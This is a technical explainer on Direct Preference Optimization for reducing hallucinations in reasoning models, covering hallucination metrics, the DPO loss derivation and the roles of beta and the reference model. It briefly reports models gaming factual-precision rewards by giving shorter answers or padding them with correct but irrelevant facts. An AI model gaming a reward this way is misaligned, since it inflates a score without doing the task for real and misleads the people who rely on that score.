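# Direct Preference Optimization for Reducing Hallucinations in Reasoning Models

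## What counts as a hallucinated reasoning step, and how is it measured?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or program has marked one response as better. Developers use it to shape a model's tone and helpfulness, and to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Hallucinations are harder to reduce in reasoning models because these models write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. Any step can contain a false statement, and many graders check only the answer.

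### Models, traces and training stages

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. Researchers who train these models call them policies and write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a policy produces response y to prompt x. In a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, y consists of a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, followed by an answer.

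Training happens in stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses, which for a reasoning model include written-out traces. Preference tuning, which includes DPO, takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the better one. In online reinforcement learning, the model samples new responses as it learns, and a reward function scores them. GRPO, a common version, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Developers skip or reorder stages, but this can cause problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model trained with DPO but without SFT first struggled to follow the format of a trace and then an answer, even after they added preference pairs about the format.

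Hallucination starts in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model fitted to text will make errors even if the text contains none. They compare generating valid statements with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, and show that the rate of generation errors is at least roughly twice the rate of classification errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones if it has rarely appeared in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. A model could escape this bound by answering "I don't know", but pretraining doesn't encourage that answer, so later training stages have to.

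### Four faults under one name

Take the question: in which year did the author of *Frankenstein* turn 20? Here are two traces.

- Good: Mary Shelley, born 1797. 1797 + 20 = 1817. Answer: 1817.
- Bad: Mary Shelley, born 1796. 1796 + 20 = 1817. Answer: 1817.

The bad trace has a wrong date and a wrong sum. The errors cancel and the answer is right.

"Born 1796" is a false factual claim, which is what most people mean by hallucination. It is false whatever the prompt contains.

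Researchers also use "hallucination" for a claim that the given evidence does not support. Suppose the prompt includes an article about *Frankenstein* that never mentions its author's birth. If the model says she was born in 1797, the claim is true but ungrounded, because it did not come from the article. The usual terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", do little to separate unsupported claims from false ones, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. In the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), an extrinsic hallucination in an image caption is an object that nobody can verify from the image, so it may be true under this definition but not under Kalai and colleagues' definition.

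Researchers classify invalid calculations, such as 1796 + 20 = 1817, as hallucinations, though some readers would call them plain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, got "2" or "3" in ten trials, and classified the error as an intrinsic hallucination. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first, so a reasoning trace can correct at least this kind of error.

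Unfaithfulness is a separate fault, in which the final answer does not depend on the trace. The good trace above could be unfaithful even though every step is true, because the model might have memorised 1817 and would have printed it whatever came before. The bad trace may also be unfaithful, since adding 20 to 1796 gives 1816, not 1817, but one suspicious example proves little. A proper test is to change 1797 to 1787 in the trace, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes to 1807.

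Since these faults come apart, a training method can cure one and leave the others alone. The cheapest training label, a comparison of the final answer with an answer key, catches none of them in the bad trace. It marks that trace as correct, and training on the label rewards the wrong date and the wrong sum along with the answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report this pattern in models that had learned from rewards for correct answers: false or unsupported claims in the trace, sometimes under a correct answer. They also read through 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. (Other groups too find reasoning models less factual than their non-reasoning counterparts.)

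### Counting supported claims

For long answers the standard measure is factual precision, the share of checkable claims in a response that evidence supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave it its usual form. They break a response y into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia:

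f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. In the bad trace, "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" passes and "Mary Shelley was born in 1796" fails, so the trace scores 1/2. The trace also contains a sum, which can't be checked against an encyclopedia.

Min and colleagues had people do this for biographies of 183 people, at about $4 a biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. These systems are old, but the finding that precision fell in the later parts of a response is still relevant to reasoning models. Min and colleagues attribute the drop partly to early errors that carry forward, and a reasoning trace is longer than a biography and depends much more on its early steps.

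An automatic version, built to save money, uses a language model to check each fact against retrieved passages. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system, but were less reliable on individual facts. That makes it adequate for a leaderboard but less suitable for DPO, which depends on judging which of two particular responses is better, where the errors do not average out.

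Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore leaves a good deal out. It skips prompts the model declines to answer, so ChatGPT's refusal to write 14.2% of the biographies probably helped its score. It ignores recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response covers. It also weighs all facts equally, which is plainly wrong for a reasoning trace, because the answer depends on Shelley's birth year and not on, say, her publisher's name.

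Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, fixed some of this. FActScore extracts everything in a text, including opinions and figures of speech that nobody could verify. VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states in the world, using the neighbouring sentences to work out what "she" or "it" refers to. It sends each claim to Google Search as a query, and a language model decides whether up to ten results support it. The final score combines precision with a rough stand-in for recall. With S supported claims out of n,

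P = S/n,  R = min(S/K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

where K is the median number of claims that the tested models make on that kind of prompt. If K is 20, a response consisting of one true sentence has perfect precision, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. The measure is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 doing the extraction and checking.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against the search results, 55% were supported and only 2.8% were contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because no search result mentioned some part of the claim. So a reported "hallucination rate" of 45%, if it is simply the share of unsupported claims, can consist almost entirely of statements that nobody has shown to be false. Such rates are still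 reasonably reliable for comparing two models on the same prompts, but not as absolute measures of hallucination.

Precision is also easy to game once it becomes a training target. Chen and colleagues found that models learned to give shorter answers with fewer facts. When the reward also favored detail, models could still raise their score by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one early model replied that he is an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third term to the reward, based on whether a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The reward still applies VeriScore only to the answer, not to the trace. The good and bad Shelley examples would therefore get the same VeriScore, since both answers make only the true claim that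 the author turned 20 in 1817.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that take images as input have their own measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects human annotators recorded for the image. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR_s is the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. If a caption lists a person, a chair, a book and a cat, but the image has no cat, CHAIR_i is 1/4.

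Later work tends to compute CHAIR_s over whole captions, which can be up to 512 tokens long in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). A longer caption has more chances to mention an absent object, so a model can improve its score on this version just by writing less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the objects present in the image that the caption mentions.

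CHAIR also needs a list of object categories fixed in advance, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes, and it doesn't count anything off the list. If a model misreads 1797 as 1796 in a photograph of a page with Shelley's dates on it, CHAIR records no error, because a year is not an object. CHAIR misses much of what goes wrong in reasoning about images for the same reason, including misread text, wrong counts, and wrong spatial relations.

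### Asking another model

A more flexible method is to have an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, decide what is true. Hallucination rates that look alike can measure quite different things, as they do on the three benchmarks Li and Ng report. On TruthfulQA, the tested model writes an answer, a fine-tuned GPT-3 predicts whether it is truthful, and the rate is the share of answers judged untruthful. HalluQA works the same way, with GPT-4 as the judge. On HaluEval, the tested model reads a question with two candidate answers and tries to pick the factual one. The rate there is the share of wrong picks, so it can count a hallucination even when the model hasn't made anything up.

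A language model that judges claims without evidence can greatly overestimate their accuracy. When Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the claims to judge, it estimated InstructGPT's factual precision at 82.1%, nearly double the human figure of 42.5%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the estimate fell to 47.6%. Although current models have far more factual knowledge than ChatGPT did in 2023, Chen and colleagues chose not to use a judge alone to score the factuality of long answers, because even the best models still hallucinate while judging.

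Judges can grade reasoning steps as well as answers. Li and Ng split a trace into sentences and have a language model compare each with the evidence. A sentence gets 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if neither. Filler such as "Wait" gets 0. Given an encyclopedia article on Shelley, "born 1796" would get −1. A wrong sum would probably get 0, because the article would neither entail nor contradict it. The method checks grounding, so it can miss invalid calculations, and it does not test faithfulness.

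### Guessing

A simple and useful measure of hallucination is how often a model names a year in response to questions for which nobody knows the year. For example, the *Beowulf* poet is unknown, so the correct response to a question about the year the poet turned 20 is that nobody knows. A model should also avoid guessing when a question has an answer that it has not learned.

Most tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Under ordinary accuracy grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that know the same things. The one that always guesses ranks above the one that admits uncertainty and never hallucinates. Of ten popular benchmarks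 they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The paper argues that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward bluffing.

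AA-Omniscience is one of the separate tests. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built it for much the same reason, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version counts a response as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Nobody can directly observe a model's knowledge, so correct answers serve as an imperfect proxy. A lucky guess counts as knowledge and is excluded from the rate.

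The rate varies widely among the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The last figure means that Astra gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. Carbon, for example, answered 58% of all questions correctly, which leaves 42%, and its 11% rate applied to that remainder is under 5% of the whole test. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, meaning the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Together with its rate of 50%, that implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. Opus therefore gets more questions right than Carbon but also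 gives nearly four times as many false answers. How much a model knows and how readily it guesses are separate quantities, and training can change one without the other. Neither measures the quality of the trace, and on a test like this the bad Shelley trace counts as a correct answer.

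## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a training loss?

Suppose a human reader or an LLM judge compares the two traces about who wrote *Frankenstein* and marks the good one as better. That judgment gives us one preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). To train on the pair, we have to convert the judgment into a loss, a number that shrinks as the model improves, so that an optimiser can work out how to adjust each of the model's weights.

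*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives such a loss from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. They then use online reinforcement learning, usually the PPO algorithm, to train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works, but it requires training several networks and sampling new responses throughout. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the sampling, and under certain assumptions it has the same optimum as RLHF.

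### Turning comparisons into scores

Both methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each response a single score r(x, y), the reward. The probability that a grader picks y_w over y_l depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. With equal scores, the grader is equally likely to pick either response. If one response scores 1 point higher, the grader has a 73% chance of picking it, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that Elo ratings in chess work the same way. It used the same model to turn people's choices between short video clips of a system's behaviour into rewards.

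Nobody observes the scores themselves, only the choices. RLHF therefore fits a reward model r_φ by minimising

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation: it finds the scores that make the graders' recorded choices most probable. It can't pin down the absolute level of the scores, though. If every response to a prompt gained 10 points, the predicted choices would stay the same. The DPO derivation depends on this gap.

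### The best policy for a given reward

In its second stage, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures the distance moved. For one prompt it is

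KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring one.

This problem has an exact solution. Written out for one prompt, with both terms under one sum, the objective is

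Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

= −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))

The second line looks like a KL divergence from π to the quantities π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), except that those quantities don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total fixes that. Call the total Z(x), the partition function, and the resulting distribution π*:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

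π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence can't go below zero, so the best policy is π*. Its probabilities are the reference model's, with each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the good and bad Shelley traces are the only two possible responses, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the good trace's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and the bad one's by 1 gives 2.96 and 0.60, which add up to Z = 3.56. Dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.83 for the good trace and 0.17 for the bad one.

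### Why Z has to go

Z is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z requires the probability and reward of each of these and of every shorter and longer response. Researchers can estimate Z from samples, but this takes a lot of computation, so although they knew the formula for π* well before DPO, they could make little direct use of it.

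Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z is still there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both of them, so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

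In the toy case, β log(π*/π_ref) is 0.37 for the good trace and −0.63 for the bad one. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so both values are too low by β log Z, which is 0.63. The difference between the two traces is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same preference probability with these values as with the true rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this trick doesn't restrict the rewards DPO can learn, provided the reference model assigns every response a nonzero probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), and DPO learns that member.

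The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, and to insert the difference into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. Two names make it easier to read. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so it is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is then just −log σ(β × margin).

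The DPO loss for each pair depends on four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). The log-probability is therefore a sum over tokens, which a model can compute in one pass over a finished response. The reference model never changes, so developers can run it over the data once and store the results. The code for the loss in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix is only a few lines long.

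### What one update does

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights θ is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has y_w and y_l the wrong way round inside σ. The main text has the correct version, which is the one here.) An optimiser steps against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down.

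The factor in front of the bracket, β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), scales the pair's gradient. If the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, σ is close to 1 and the factor is close to β. Once the reward is much higher for the chosen response, σ is close to 0 and the pair has little further effect on training.

This weighting is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) without the weighting. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower bound, so an optimiser can keep lowering that of the rejected response indefinitely and ruin the model in the process. In DPO, the gradient shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows.

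### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and a pair of long traces. The reference model gives the chosen trace a log-probability of −120 (a probability of about 1 in 10^52) and the rejected trace −118, so it is about seven times as likely to write the rejected trace.

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.1 × σ(0) = 0.05.

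Suppose that after some training the policy gives the chosen trace −115 and the rejected trace −125.

- Log-ratio of the chosen trace: −115 − (−120) = 5
- Log-ratio of the rejected trace: −125 − (−118) = −7
- Margin: 5 − (−7) = 12
- Loss: −log σ(0.1 × 12) = −log σ(1.2) = 0.263
- Gradient weight: 0.1 × σ(−1.2) = 0.023

The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.7. Fed into the Bradley-Terry model, they predict that a grader would pick the chosen trace 77% of the time. The pair now pulls on the weights less than half as hard as it did at the start. Other margins give these values:

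| Margin | Predicted chance that a grader picks y_w | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 23% | 1.463 | 0.077 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 77% | 0.263 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The loss depends only on the margin. Any changes that produce a margin of 12 would give the same 0.263, even if they made the chosen trace less likely than before. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the loss measures improvement over the reference model, not whether the policy prefers the chosen response. If the policy had moved only to −119.5 and −118.5, the loss would have fallen to 0.644 while the rejected trace remained more likely.

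### What the derivation assumes

The equivalence with RLHF is a theorem, and its conditions are demanding.

DPO makes the strong assumption that one score per response can explain the graders' choices. Suppose graders pick trace A over trace B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, so A must lead C by 2 points, and graders must pick A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly when the score differences around every triangle of responses sum to zero. They also show that a larger model doesn't help if the preferences break this rule, because no set of scores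 can fit them.

Real preferences probably often violate this assumption. A grader may prioritize accuracy in one comparison, detail in the next and clarity in a third, and different graders weigh these qualities differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences, a single scalar reward and the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, and describes them as often violated in practice.

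Factual errors raise a different difficulty because the true preference may be close to 100%. Any competent grader who checks the sum will pick 1797 + 20 = 1817 over 1796 + 20 = 1817. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of exactly 100% requires an infinite gap in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

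Small samples produce the same effect when opinion is divided. If 80% of graders would prefer one response but the data contain a single comparison, the preference in the data is 100%. As the last row of the table shows, the loss is still above zero at a margin of 50, and a larger margin would reduce it further. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model tends to underfit and so never reaches the extreme scores. Developers using DPO can stop training early or switch to a loss with a finite target for the margin, such as the one proposed in the same paper.

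The closed-form solution also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A neural network can't, because all responses share the same weights, so a change that helps one will affect others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example of the harm this can cause. Three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the policy starts by giving each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable weight, and increasing it makes the second-best response more likely and the best one less likely. Most of the preference pairs compare the second-best response with the worst, so DPO increases the weight to fit them, and the policy ends with a lower average reward than it started with. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labelled data that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A real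 model has billions of weights, so this example doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

Finally, the pairs have to cover enough of the responses the model might write, because the loss refers only to responses in the training data. When training lowers the probability of a rejected trace, that probability moves to other responses. The loss falls furthest if it all goes to the chosen trace, but it also falls if it all goes to a third trace that no grader has seen, however bad that trace is. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO is only guaranteed to reach the optimum under global coverage, which roughly means that the data distribution gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. Online reinforcement learning can work with coverage of only the policies near the reference model, because it samples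 from the current policy and can measure directly how far that policy has drifted. Global coverage is already a strong condition for short replies, and it is hard to see how any dataset could meet it for reasoning traces that run to thousands of tokens.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss takes four log-probabilities, β, and a label for which response is better. None of these inputs measures whether a response is true, so any effect DPO has on hallucination must come from the preference pairs. If a grader marks the bad Shelley trace as the better one, the same formula trains the policy to write 1796. If the grader looks only at final answers, the two traces tie because both end in 1817, and they give DPO no preference pair to learn from.

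DPO scores each trace as a whole, so even a perfect grader can only convey which trace is better overall. The derivation treats the entire response as one action with one reward. The log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens in the trace, and the loss uses only the total. During an update, every token of the chosen trace gets the same weight, 0.050 at the start of the worked example, whether it belongs to a crucial date or a filler word. If the chosen trace is better overall but contains a false step, the update raises the probability of that step along with the rest.

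More optimistically, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate action, and shows that β log(π_θ/π_ref) for a single token can serve as that token's reward. On this view, DPO can learn which parts of a response deserve the credit. But the labels cover only whole responses and don't mark where the error is, so the policy has to learn this from regularities across many pairs.

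### What the first experiments tested

Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved reasoning traces or measured hallucination.

The first task was sentiment control, in which GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings. Because the classifier was also the true reward, this was the only task that could show how well DPO solves the problem it was derived from. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores, which is good evidence that the derivation works when its assumptions roughly hold.

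In the second task, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. When the models summarised news articles without further training, their win rates fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

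The third task was dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and a public dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that is far too slow for everyday use.

GPT-4's judgments in these results measured preference rather than factual accuracy. Its instructions for summaries asked which one better covered the important points without irrelevant detail, and its instructions for dialogue asked which response was more helpful. Neither mentioned accuracy. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another, so it was a fair stand-in for their preferences.

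A sample dialogue in the paper's appendix shows the difference. A user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The reference answer from the dataset offers to help and asks what the user wants to write about. The DPO model instead answers with a confident paragraph of history that wrongly states that African Americans were then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States. GPT-4 picked the DPO answer as more helpful, on the grounds that it provided more detailed information.

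## What do the reference model and β control?

The reference model and β control how far DPO moves a model in the direction set by the preference pairs. Developers choose the reference model and β before training, and a poor choice can leave the model hallucinating even if every label is correct.

### The odds rule

For a given reward r, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the rescaling factor Z:

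π*(y_1|x) / π*(y_2|x) = [π_ref(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] × exp((r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)) / β)

After training, the odds of y_1 against y_2 (the left side) equal their odds under the reference model times exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the reference model answers the Shelley question with the good trace 20% of the time and the bad trace 80% of the time, which makes the odds 0.25. Suppose also that the good trace's reward is 1 point higher, so a grader would pick it in 73% of comparisons. The outcome then depends heavily on β:

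| β | Odds multiplied by | Good trace after training | Bad trace after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the optimal policy still generates the false birth year more than half the time, even though every label is correct and training has fully succeeded. The reward gap of 1 is too small to offset the penalty for moving further from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost never generates the bad trace.

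The reference odds matter just as much. If the reference model writes the good trace once for every million bad ones, the optimal policy writes it about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 7 times in a million at β = 0.5. If the reference model never writes the good trace, no finite reward can raise its odds above zero. At its optimum, DPO only reweights responses that the reference model can already produce. (A neural network gives every response some probability above zero, but for a long trace it can be too small to matter.) DPO is therefore a reasonable tool for a model that sometimes writes 1797 and sometimes 1796, but a poor one for a model that has never learned the date.

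### How quickly a pair stops mattering

The odds rule describes the end point. On the way there, β also sets how long each pair keeps influencing the model, because the weight on a pair's gradient is β · σ(−β × margin). The weight starts at β/2 and falls as the margin grows:

| β | Weight at the start | Weight at a margin of 12 | Share of the starting weight | Margin at which 10% of the weight is left |
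|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0012 | 0.5% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 46% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0047 | 94% | 294 |

A margin of 12 means the odds of the chosen trace against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 163,000 since the start of training. At that point, training on the pair is practically over if β = 0.5 but has hardly begun if β = 0.01.

Long traces reach such margins easily, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If each token of a 3,000-token trace becomes 0.4% more likely on average, the trace's log-ratio is about 12. A value of β that works for short replies may therefore stop training on long traces much too soon.

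Most papers say that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, but *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a separate β for each pair, describes larger values as enforcing stronger updates. Both descriptions are partly right, because a larger β makes the first step bigger but also makes the steps shrink sooner. The bigger first step matters less with Adam, a common optimiser, because Adam largely cancels out any constant factor in the gradient.

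### One-sided labels

The odds rule restrains the policy only if the reward gap is finite, but one-sided labels, which always favor the same trace, imply an infinite gap. Labels are normally one-sided because each trace in a typical dataset appears in only one pair, so it is either always chosen or always rejected.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect of such labels using a toy policy with three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contained one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every regularisation strength they tried. They also report that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it has never won a comparison.

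Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

L_IPO = E[(margin − 1/(2β))²]

IPO gives the margin a target, which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01 (β is written as τ in the original notation). The loss rises again if the margin overshoots this target. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and graders always pick the same one. After training, DPO assigns 100% probability to the preferred response for every β. IPO assigns it 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so β once again controls the distance from the reference model.

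However, IPO still controls only the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's, but not the probability of each response. Like DPO, IPO therefore allows both responses to become a thousand times less likely, as long as the margin stays the same.

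Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for the effects of unlimited margins in a real language model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten epochs (passes over the same preference data) and tested it on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Despite the KL penalty implied by the loss, these errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten, while accuracy fell steadily from 47.6% after the first epoch to 42.9% after the last.

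They then put a ceiling on β × margin, and set it lower for prompts on which the reference model is less certain. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it has no further effect on the weights. With this change, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight epochs, 35% fewer than with standard DPO, and its accuracy stayed at about 47.6%. The original model scored 47.8%, so the ceiling prevented damage but did not improve accuracy. These results suggest that the number of epochs restrains a DPO model at least as much as β does, so developers who report only β describe the setting incompletely.

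### Experiments that vary β

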